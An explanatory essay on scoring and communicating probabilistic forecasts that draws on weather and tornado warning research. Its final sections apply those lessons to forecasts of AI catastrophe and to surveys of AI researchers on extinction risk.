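Just before the national program began, the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office tested whether its forecasters could produce trustworthy percentages. From February 1963 to January 1965, the forecaster on duty wrote down a chance of rain four times a day for each 12-hour period ahead. The forecasters used their own judgment, usually in steps of 10%. A rain gauge at the airport settled each forecast. Stallard then sorted the forecasts by the stated chance and counted how often it had rained. These are the results for periods starting 12 hours after the weather map that the forecaster worked from:

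| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |

(The halves come from forecasts of 15% and 25%, which Stallard split between the neighboring rows.)

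The match is remarkably close, partly by luck. With only 23 forecasts of 50%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have seen rain on 40% or 60% of those occasions. The forecasters also seem to have disliked saying 50%, since they said 60% almost three times as often.

Calibration alone would not have made these forecasts useful. It rained in 18% of the periods, so someone who said 18% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell wet periods from dry ones. To measure what the forecasters added, Stallard compared them with a constant forecast of 22.5%, Philadelphia's long-run average. The constant forecast's average Brier score works out at about 0.15, and the forecasters scored 0.09, an improvement of 41%.

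Stallard also divided up the distance to a perfect score, using a method from the meteorologist Frederick Sanders:

improvement = 100 − reliability penalty − resolution penalty

The reliability penalty grows with the gap between the stated chances and the observed frequencies. The resolution penalty grows when rainy and dry days end up in the same group, as they do among the 50% forecasts. Both are percentages of the rival's score. For the forecasts in the table, subtracting a reliability penalty of 0 and a resolution penalty of 59 from 100 leaves 41. Almost all of the remaining error came from knowing too little about the weather rather than from stating the wrong level of confidence.

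For periods starting 36 hours ahead, the sum was 5 = 100 − 4 − 91, so the forecasters barely beat the long-run average. It rained on only 5 of the 16 occasions when they said 50%. Stallard concluded that at this range the average forecaster could not distinguish probabilities 10 points apart above 40%. He recommended giving the public probabilities in steps of 10% for the first day, but in steps of 20% above a 20% chance for the most distant period. The bureau could learn from the record how fine a scale its forecasters' skill justified, as well as whether they were right on average.

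### How a record makes a percentage usable

A reader who has a forecaster's record can correct for that forecaster's habits. Epstein worked out how, and Wilks sets out the result. Suppose a reader's initial trust in a forecaster is worth as much as L past forecasts. The forecaster has stated the same chance p on n occasions, and it rained on r of them. The next time the forecaster says p, the reader should estimate the chance of rain as

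(L × p + r) / (L + n)

Epstein set his own initial trust in the new rain forecasts at L = 10, a very cautious value. From a forecast of 50%, he could conclude only that the real chance was almost certainly between 5% and 95%. If it rained on fifty of the first hundred days with such a forecast, his estimate would still be 50%, but its standard deviation would fall from 15 percentage points to less than 5. If it rained on only thirty, he should read the next "50%" as about 32%.

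The same record lets forecasters correct themselves, which Epstein called quality control. They state a chance, check the gauge for the outcome, use the score to see which of their percentages are off, and adjust the next forecast. The Philadelphia trial can't show how much of the forecasters' skill came from this feedback, because it had no comparison group without it. But forecasters could not have discovered a bias at 50%, or known that they had corrected it, without recording their forecasts and counting the outcomes.

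Wilks cites about 12,000 rain forecasts made across the United States in half of 1980 alone, enough to reduce the uncertainty about how often rain follows a stated chance to around 2.5 percentage points. Neighboring cities share storms, much as neighboring states share polling errors, so these are not 12,000 independent tests. Even so, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler wrote in *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984) that no other field had such large sets of closely evaluated probability forecasts.

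### What a 30% chance of rain refers to

The probability of precipitation is officially the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in melted snow, will fall at a given point during a stated period, which is a narrower definition than most people expect. The American Meteorological Society explains that if a forecast covers a whole county, the percentage is the chance of rain at each point in the county, not the chance of rain somewhere within it.

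Epstein showed how far apart those two chances can be. In a simplified model with circular patches of rain scattered at random, let P be the chance of rain at a point and A the chance of rain anywhere in the forecast area. If Q is the size of a rain patch relative to the forecast area, then

1 − A = (1 − P)^k, where k = (1 + 1/√Q)²

When every point in a forecast area has a 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain somewhere in the area depends on the size of the rain patches. It is 35% if the rain comes in a system a hundred times larger than the area, 76% if the patches are as large as the area, and practically 100% if they are small showers that each cover a hundredth of it.

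The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* lists common mistakes about the percentage in a rain forecast, such as reading it as the share of the area that will get wet, the share of the time that it will rain, or a measure of how heavy the rain will be. Even with a 100% chance, it may rain for only a minute. The mistake about area is understandable, because if showers are certain to cover a random 30% of a county, each point in it does have a 30% chance of rain.

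Psychologists who tested the public found that people misunderstood the event being forecast more often than the number. Allan Murphy and colleagues (1980) concluded that people had no trouble with "30% chance" but had trouble "understanding exactly what the probability refers to", as quoted by Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in New York and four European cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. According to Gill, most New Yorkers took it as a 3-in-10 chance of rain, while most people in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Gill attributes the difference to New York's long experience with rain percentages.

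The results of these surveys depend heavily on which answer the researchers count as correct. Gill describes the New Yorkers' correct answer as a chance of rain "somewhere in the city". That is wrong by the official definition, and on a showery day it is wrong by a wide margin. Gigerenzer prefers to explain a 30% chance as rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow, yet the National Weather Service warns readers not to take the percentage as a count of how often this weather pattern brought rain in the past. When Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota (2018) added the option that 30% of the forecasters' simulations predict rain, the vast majority of people chose it. This may mean that people understand rain forecasts better than the earlier surveys suggested, or only that they can recognize an answer that sounds right.

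When the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues added the chance of *no* rain to the forecast, significantly fewer people mistook the percentage for an area or a length of time (Mylne 2023, *Communicating Probability Forecasts*). A small pie chart next to the number also helped, and it produced the fewest misunderstandings of the icons the team tested.

### The wet bias

Scoring forecasts improves them only if forecasters care about their scores. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked the rain forecasts of The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, and found that it overstated small chances of rain, a tendency known as the wet bias. The usual explanation is that viewers blame the forecaster if they get soaked after hearing "5%" but are pleasantly surprised if they stay dry after hearing "20%".

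If a broadcaster says 20% when the real chance is 5%, the exaggeration adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the expected Brier score. That penalty is small to a broadcaster who cares more about complaints than accuracy. But the exaggeration also harms viewers. Someone for whom a precaution is worthwhile only above a 10% chance will take it on every one of these days, although the real chance doesn't justify it.

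Epstein had proposed a test that would expose this habit. A forecaster who believes there is a one-in-three chance of rain should be equally willing to take either side of a small bet at 2 to 1. A broadcaster who says 20% but believes 5% would be glad to bet against rain at the broadcast odds. The bias alone does not prove that anyone changed the numbers on purpose, since a badly corrected model could produce the same pattern. But outsiders can find the bias in either case if there is a public record of forecasts and outcomes.

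### Ensembles

Forecasters in the 1960s chose their percentages by judgment. Since 1992, the major weather agencies have also used ensembles, which are many runs of a weather model from slightly different starting points. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow quickly, so runs that begin almost alike can end in different weather. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain, the raw estimate of the chance of rain is 30%. Epstein had used this method in a 1969 paper, but only to check another one.

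The raw percentages from early ensembles were overconfident, like the forecasts that put Clinton's chances at 99%. The runs resembled each other too much, so they missed some of the real uncertainty, according to *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019). Meteorologists could correct this because they had past forecasts to compare with past weather. They used that record to fit statistical corrections that made the percentages match the observed frequencies. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes a public website for the Pacific Northwest that gave corrected chances of freezing temperatures and heavy rain, along with a range for the temperature. The site drew about two million visits in its first years.

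Most weather services were slower to pass such information on. Fundel and colleagues, several of whom work at the German weather service, wrote in 2019 that forecasters still rarely gave probabilities to outside users, because they worried that people would misunderstand or reject them.

### The Grand Forks flood

The best-known example of the harm from withholding uncertainty is the Red River flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997. The National Weather Service had warned of a record flood months in advance. Its outlook gave two numbers, an expected flood stage and a lower one, but did not say how far off they might be. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006), people in the city read the numbers in various ways, but generally did not realize that the river could rise much higher than either. The city based its preparations on the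 early outlook. The forecasts stayed several feet too low until a few days before the crest, and the flood did major damage.

Many residents blamed the weather service for getting the forecast wrong. The city engineer, Ken Vein, said that with proper notice "we could have protected the city to almost any elevation". But the political scientist Roger Pielke later found that the crest was within the range of error expected for such a forecast. The people building the defenses did not know how far off the prediction could be, although the forecasters knew it was uncertain.

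Nobody can be sure that a range would have saved the city. Vein was speaking after the flood, and a council that had seen a small chance of a much higher crest would still have had to decide whether to pay for several more feet of sandbags. Given just the two numbers, the city didn't know it had that decision to make. The National Research Council says only that a fuller forecast "may have led to better flood management decisions", and prints a newer river forecast that shows the chance of reaching each level.

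The council used Grand Forks to argue that forecasts should routinely include uncertainty. At the time, the weather service's public forecasts gave probabilities only for rain. They gave single values for everything else, in the same format for all seven days, as though the seventh day were as certain as the first. The council called this scientifically invalid and asked the service to rebuild its forecasting software to produce probabilities for most kinds of weather. It also wanted forecasters to use plain English in their technical discussions, which many ordinary people already read for hints of doubt.

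A published probability does not by itself show how much the forecaster knows. The service's seasonal outlooks marked some regions "EC", for equal chances of above-normal, normal and below-normal conditions. The council pointed out that the label could mean either that forecasters considered the three equally likely or that none of their methods had any skill there. A reader might well treat a well-founded forecast of equal chances differently from an admission of ignorance.

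### Decisions with and without probabilities

Experiments can test whether people make better decisions when they see a forecast's uncertainty. The simplest test is a choice with known costs. If salting a road costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $5,000, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. Economists call this the cost-loss threshold, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. People with different costs should act at different probabilities, so no single yes-or-no forecast can suit them all. Fundel and colleagues report that when researchers asked German emergency managers at what probability they would start preparing for a storm, about 30% of them chose 50% and about 35% chose 70%.

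Joslyn and colleagues ran a series of decision experiments at the University of Washington. Raftery, who worked on the same project, reports that people who received calibrated probabilities made better weather-related decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who did not. In one experiment, participants decided whether to post an advisory for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they read the chance of winds above 20 knots, the event they had to act on, but far more when they read the chance of winds below 20 knots, although each number can be worked out from the other.

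Mylne, of the British Met Office, reviews similar experiments that Mark Roulston and Todd Kaplan ran with students at the University of Exeter. In one, participants saw temperature forecasts and earned money for picking the more probable of several outcomes. Those who saw only a single temperature were right 68.5% of the time, and those who also saw the uncertainty were right 85.2% of the time. Most of the difference came from questions where the spread of possible temperatures changed the best answer. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only the single number did slightly better on questions where the spread didn't change the answer, so the extra information may have distracted a few of those who saw it.

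In the other Exeter experiment, participants played the role of a road manager. One group saw only a forecast temperature and knew the typical size of the errors. A second group also saw how uncertain the forecast was each day, and a third saw both that uncertainty and the chance of freezing. The second group made more money than the first. The third did no better than the second, even though the chance of freezing was the number they needed to compare with the threshold. Few participants came close to the best possible result. They evidently used the uncertainty as a rough guide instead of doing the division.

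Since students may be unusually good at such tasks, the Met Office also put a game online in which more than 8,000 people ran an ice cream business. Players who were shown the probability of rain scored better on average than those who saw only a weather symbol, who greatly overestimated how likely rain was. A specific number worked better than "high", "medium" or "low". But the players had chosen to play a weather game, so they weren't a random sample either.

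Joslyn and her colleague Sonia Savelli found that people given a single-number forecast still assume it is uncertain, guess their own margins of error, and expect biases that mostly don't exist. In a small flood-control exercise that Mylne describes, participants who weren't told the uncertainty were more cautious than those who were, and wasted money on protection.

### How strong the evidence is

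In their 2022 review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, Ripberger and colleagues gathered 327 studies on communicating probabilities in weather and other fields, such as medicine. Two researchers rated each study from 1 to 3 on whether its participants resembled the public, whether its design could show cause and effect, and how relevant it was to weather. The studies of whether people understand and use probabilities received high ratings. In nearly all of them, people who saw a probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, or understood it better than people who saw a prediction without one.

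The studies of words and phrases did worse, generally scoring low on the ratings. Scores were especially low for studies of directionality, psychologists' favored explanation for why forecasters lose more trust by saying "unlikely" than by saying "20%". Studies of numerical formats were better at showing cause and effect, but their participants were rarely representative. The evidence that the public can use probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence for most of the detailed advice on how to phrase them.

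Even so, some of that advice rests on many studies. Ripberger and colleagues agree with Budescu that forecasters should print a number beside any verbal probability, and they prefer the number alone or first when understanding matters most. They also recommend that forecasters describe the event. Their example for Oklahoma City gives a 2% chance of a tornado and explains that on 1 in 50 days like today, a tornado will occur within 25 miles of the reader. They call the step from findings to recommendations the most subjective part of their work.

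In one study, broad admissions of uncertainty, such as saying that nobody can ever know what will happen, undermined trust. Four others found that people misread probabilities that contradict what they already believe on political subjects such as climate change and gun control, and one of the four found that more numerate people were especially prone to this. Rain forecasts rarely have this problem. Not every study finds that numbers work better than words. *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public* (Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut, 2022) found that people responded to a warning in the same way whether it gave the chance in words or in numbers. It helped more to tell them how low the probability usually is when a weather service issues a warning, so that they had something to compare it with.

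### Recent practice and the hurricane cone

Weather services have moved unevenly toward publishing more probabilities. The US National Weather Service assigns fixed percentages to its terms for rain, so "slight chance" means 20%, and it is asking its regional offices to use more probabilistic information, according to Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*. In 2023 the Met Office was about to base its forecasts entirely on ensembles. Its research suggested saying "chance", because some people find "probability" off-putting, and avoiding figures such as 73%, which they found too precise. The evidence that services can draw on is still lopsided. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, looked at reviews of risk communication in every field and found that most concern health.

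The hurricane cone is familiar, but it shows something different from what its readers want to know. The National Hurricane Center draws it around the forecast track of a storm's center. Gill praised the cone in 2008 for stopping people from fixing on a single line and assuming they were safe if the line missed them. Gill also quotes the note printed on the graphic, which says that the *eye* should stay inside the cone if the forecast error is *average*. Readers can easily overlook both conditions. Damaging winds can reach far beyond the eye, and larger errors than average will sometimes take the eye outside the cone.

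Residents want to know the chance of dangerous wind at home, and by 2006 the center was already testing a map that showed the probability of winds above 39 miles per hour at each place over the next five days. The map combines uncertainty about the track with the size of the storm, which readers of the cone have to do themselves. In August 2024 the center began issuing an experimental version of the cone that also colors inland areas under storm watches and warnings. This version keeps the familiar picture and adds the places where people should act, including places outside the cone.

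### What wording improved and what practice improved

Forecasters became well calibrated by checking their forecasts against outcomes. The Philadelphia table, the corrected ensembles and the discovery of the wet bias all required someone to compare many stated probabilities with what happened. Rewording a 30% forecast or adding a pie chart to it does not make it better calibrated.

Rewording forecasts to add the chance of no rain, or to give the chance of wind strong enough to trigger an advisory, reduced readers' errors within a single session. Decades of daily forecasts have done less to teach people what a "chance of rain" means. Ripberger and colleagues cite several surveys, some of them American, in which a majority or a substantial proportion of respondents could not say what the phrase refers to. New Yorkers did better than Europeans in Gigerenzer's survey, but differences between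 the cities other than their forecasts may explain the gap.

People may learn to use a percentage through practice without learning how it is defined. Someone who has learned to take an umbrella at 40% and leave it at home at 20% has little need to know that the percentage is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation. Fundel and colleagues relied on this kind of learning when they gave probabilities to emergency managers, road crews and power-grid operators, including some who had said they would prefer a single forecast. They argue that users have to try such forecasts in their daily work before they can judge them, and that people's stated preferences poorly predict what they then use.

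Both kinds of learning need recurring events. The German weather service considered its probabilities well calibrated for weather that occurs in a given place on about one to ten days a year. For rarer weather, its checks did not give stable results.

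## Warnings of dangers that do not arrive

Election forecasters usually name a favorite, and people expect the favorite to win. Lim, Liu and Egnoto note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that in the United States, no tornado follows about three in four tornado warnings. Most estimates of AI risk are closer to tornado warnings than to election calls. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by a certain date expects the date to pass safely. If it does, that person will look like an alarmist, although the safe outcome is only slightly stronger evidence for a 1% forecast than for a 10% one.

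### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he wrote down whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. He then reported that more than 95% of his forecasts had been correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranged the results in four cells:

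| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 were right (28 of "tornado" and 2,680 of "no tornado"), or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

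The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure here because tornadoes are so rare that the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado dominate the score. The measure also treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed tornado. Finley made 95 errors, and someone who never warned would have made only 51. But Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes that the other person would have missed, but also gave 72 false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (72 divided by 28) should prefer Finley's forecasts.

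Gilbert proposed ignoring the correct "no tornado" forecasts. Finley's 28 hits were 23% of the 123 occasions on which he forecast a tornado or somebody saw one. Gilbert then allowed for luck. A person who scattered 100 tornado warnings at random would have hit 1.8 tornadoes on average, and subtracting those from both numbers leaves a score of 0.22. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest, and worked out the infallible forecaster's share. It equals the fraction of tornadoes forecast minus the fraction of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm:

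28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52

A forecaster who never warns scores zero on both measures. Finley's two scores differ because Gilbert's measure penalizes false alarms much more heavily when the event is rare. Choosing between the measures requires deciding how many false alarms to accept for each tornado correctly forecast, which depends on what people can do with a warning. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit from a forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

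### When a 5% warning is worth acting on

The cost-loss threshold, which was 20% in the road-salting example, comes from the simplest modern version of that calculation. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that protection would prevent, and p the chance of the event. People who protect themselves pay C whatever happens. People who don't will lose L with probability p, which costs them pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

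C < pL, or equivalently p > C/L

Suppose a shop stands beside a river. Moving the stock upstairs costs $1,000, and a flood would destroy $50,000 worth of it, so the threshold for moving it is a 2% chance of a flood. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance on 20 occasions, an owner who moves the stock every time spends $20,000, while an owner who never moves it should expect one flood and a loss of $50,000. Acting on the warnings saves $30,000 on average, even though a flood follows only one warning in 20.

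The savings may take a long time to appear. If the warnings are independent and well calibrated, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will pass without a flood. The careful owner will then have spent $20,000 without preventing any damage, and a neighbor who ignored every warning will seem to have had better judgment.

By the same reasoning, Finley's forecasts could help people decide when to take precautions, which a constant forecast of "no tornado" could not. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so anyone whose threshold for acting lay between those two figures would have done best to take precautions only when he warned. These are the chances of a tornado somewhere in a large district, and the chance at any one farm was far smaller.

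The threshold is higher when protection is only partly effective. If moving the stock saved just a tenth of it, the owner would prevent a loss of $5,000 instead of $50,000, and the threshold would rise to 20%. But an owner whom a single flood would bankrupt has good reason to act at a lower probability than C/L, because the formula treats a large loss as a simple multiple of a small one.

### Do false alarms wear out trust?

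The shop owner saves money only by continuing to act on warnings after many of the dangers have not arrived. Forecasters have long worried that people stop acting on warnings after such experiences, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with higher and lower false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. But the records don't show how people responded to warnings, so an unmeasured difference between the areas could account for some of the extra deaths.

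For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households, each within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of them tornadoes. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio 10 percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%. Lacking a family emergency plan also lowered the odds of acting, by about as much as a 38-point increase in the ratio.

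The 804 interviews are weaker evidence than they may seem, because everyone in a county lives with the same ratio. The study therefore compares at most 17 ratios, and any other difference between those counties could have influenced the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge significant caution.

The researchers also asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10. 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, people's answers were unrelated to their county's ratio and did not predict who took action. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. If false alarms do make people less responsive, they apparently do so even though people can't report how many there have been.

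Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure for their counties averaged about 87%. The actual figure predicted neither their guesses nor whether they said they had acted on a past warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and 38% said they would second-guess it. People reported far more relief than anger.

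A small sample can't explain why the two surveys disagree. A rough margin of error calculated from the p-values in Lim and colleagues excludes an effect as large as the one in the telephone interviews. But the surveys covered different populations. About 30% of the online participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been a false alarm, so the online survey provides little evidence about places where warnings are usually right. The telephone interviewers also asked about an event from the past few weeks, while the online participants had to recall an earlier one.

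A third study, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), combined a large regional survey with weather service archives. It found that people's impressions of the warning system's accuracy partly reflected local experience. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the weather service less and said they would be less likely to act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes count as errors too, so a service can't protect its reputation just by warning less often.

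People may also fail to act on a warning for reasons other than distrust. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. The local forecast office had issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day. The survivors had followed the danger closely and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a researcher who counts only who took shelter could mistake a lack of shelters for complacency.

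Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible, but they don't support the common belief that the public stops listening after a few false alarms. Many Americans in the areas studied still acted on warnings after years in which most had been false.

### Does a probability soften the effect?

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage a town's roads for 60 simulated winter nights. The costs were the same as in the earlier road example, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised the students each night. The researchers varied the share of its salting recommendations that were false alarms, from 53% to 68%, by changing the probability of freezing at which it recommended salt.

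Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions. When the advice was too cautious, the students wasted money or stopped following it, and when it was too relaxed, it missed icy nights. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Other researchers have cited this result as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but few people would notice a four-point change over 60 nights.

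Adding the chance of freezing to the advice helped more. With the computer set to the best threshold, including the probability lowered the average expected cost per night from about $1,050 to $991. Perfect play would have cost $920. Students also followed the advice more often. The benefit was similar whether false alarms were more or less frequent, so the probability seems to have improved decisions generally rather than specifically countering the effect of false alarms. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes a similar result from two experiments, in which people trusted tornado warnings more and understood the danger better when the warnings included a probability.

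A low probability can also discourage people from taking a precaution they need. In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, students could buy a special treatment against a rare drop below 0°F. It cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so it was worth buying whenever the chance of such cold was above 17%. When the chance was 24%, 74% of the students who saw only the forecast temperature bought the treatment, compared with 18% of those who also saw the probability. A third group read that the odds were 9.5 times greater than on a typical winter night, and 91% of them bought it.

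The comparison with a typical night also had a drawback, because 41% of the students who saw it bought the treatment even when the chance was 10%, too low to justify buying it. Only about two dozen students saw each combination of chance and wording, and each made a single decision, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between 18% and 74% is large, and it conflicts with the usual advice that a number always helps.

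### Blame after a snowstorm and a flood

In January 2015 forecasters warned New York City of a potentially historic blizzard. The Daily Beast's *Why #BlizzardOf2015 Was a Bust* (2015) reports that the National Weather Service predicted 20 to 30 inches of snow, and that the city shut its subway for a snowstorm for the first time. About 8 inches had fallen in Manhattan when the article appeared. Forecasters were right that a major storm was coming, but it passed 75 to 100 miles east of its expected track. More than 30 inches fell in the worst-hit places, in a band from eastern Long Island toward Boston.

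Gary Szatkowski, a weather service forecaster in New Jersey, apologized on Twitter to officials who had made hard decisions "expecting us to get it right, and we didn't". The director of the weather service, Louis Uccellini, said instead that the agency had not done enough to communicate how uncertain the forecast was, according to The Washington Post's *Why the snow forecast for New York City was so bad* (2015). Meteorologists knew about the uncertainty. The European forecasting center ECMWF later noted that its ensemble had also generally put the storm too far west, but had shown more uncertainty for New York than for Boston.

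CBS News' *Blizzard 2015* (2015) reports that Governor Andrew Cuomo defended the shutdown by recalling a storm in Buffalo two months earlier that was far worse than predicted, and said it was always better to overreact. The cost-loss threshold doesn't justify overreacting every time, because closing a subway system is expensive. Whether the closure was worthwhile depended on the chance of a paralyzing snowfall, which the public forecast of 20 to 30 inches did not include.

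Forecasters can also take the blame when the danger they warned of does arrive. Early on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded in Kerr County, Texas. More than 130 people died in floods across central Texas that weekend, including 27 campers and counselors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m., and its most urgent alert, a flash flood emergency, shortly after 4 a.m. Nim Kidd, the head of the state's emergency management agency, complained that none of the forecasts had predicted so much rain there. Independent meteorologists defended the forecasters, since nobody can predict many hours ahead exactly where such a storm will stall. Many people were asleep when the warnings came, and the county had no flood sirens along the river.

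Kidd was right that more rain fell than the forecasts had indicated, but for people sleeping beside a river, knowing whether to move mattered more than an accurate total. Moving uphill for one night is a small burden compared with losing a life, so even a small chance of a severe flood would have justified it. A flood watch means that flooding is possible, but it doesn't give the probability, so people have to guess whether the chance is high enough to act on.

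### What does not carry over to AI

Weather services can adjust their warnings because they issue so many. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning. They now give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and leave people less time to take cover. Researchers can study whether that saves lives by using data from thousands of warnings. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time had about equal effects on casualties, so the service had nothing to gain by trading one for the other.

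Nobody can measure the skill behind a single warning about AI in this way. Peirce could measure Finley's skill because 51 tornadoes had occurred. His formula divides by the number of tornadoes, so it can't be used for a danger that has never happened. A person who says every year that AI will not cause a catastrophe has a perfect record so far, just as someone who never forecast tornadoes would have had in any week without one. Neither that record nor the record of someone who has warned every year can show whether the person knows anything about AI.

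The cost-loss threshold still applies to a single decision, but its inputs are much harder to find. A precaution with a threshold of 1% is worth taking if the risk is 3%, as specialists in the 2022 tournament estimated, but not if it is 0.4%, as superforecasters estimated. Neither group has a record on such events that would show which estimate to use. People also disagree about how much harm slowing AI development would do, including by delaying its benefits, and about how much of the danger a given precaution would remove. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can therefore reasonably support opposite policies.

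The shop owner could also expect savings from later warnings to make up for wasted effort on earlier ones. A society that takes an expensive precaution against a single AI catastrophe can't rely on later warnings in this way. If nothing happens, it may never learn whether the precaution worked or the danger was never there. If it takes no precaution and the catastrophe is extinction, it can't apply the lesson to a later warning.

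The research on false alarms also transfers only loosely. A tornado warning comes from one agency and expires within the hour, so anyone can see whether it has failed. AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and often have no deadline, so a particular warning may never clearly become a false alarm. Critics have called AI forecasts false alarms anyway, but they and their readers may not mean the same thing by the term. In the telephone interviews about tornadoes, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% defined it as a warning that nobody should have given.

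## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk

Since no AI catastrophe has happened, every published estimate of the risk is somebody's judgment. In September 2026, for example, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Nobody can score that warning, because it gives no probability or date. Researchers who run surveys and tournaments instead ask many people the same question, usually about a defined event and often with a deadline. The results still depend on who answers and how the researchers phrase the question.

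### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest surveys. In the fall of 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in the past year in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare their answers with those from a smaller survey in 2022, which drew on only two conferences. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers gave each person just one of these questions about extinction:

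| Event | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

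All three events include disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive, and only the last has a deadline. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Someone who quotes the median of 5% and someone who quotes the mean of 16% can therefore both be summarizing the same answers correctly.

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey, which is normal for a large survey of experts. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the estimates are too high. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who didn't take the survey considered the risk negligible, that would be 6% to 8% of the people contacted. The true share is probably much closer to the survey's figures than to that extreme, but we can't tell how close from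 the answers alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, the survey's leader argues that critics have underestimated its methods, perhaps in part because the 2022 write-up described them too briefly.

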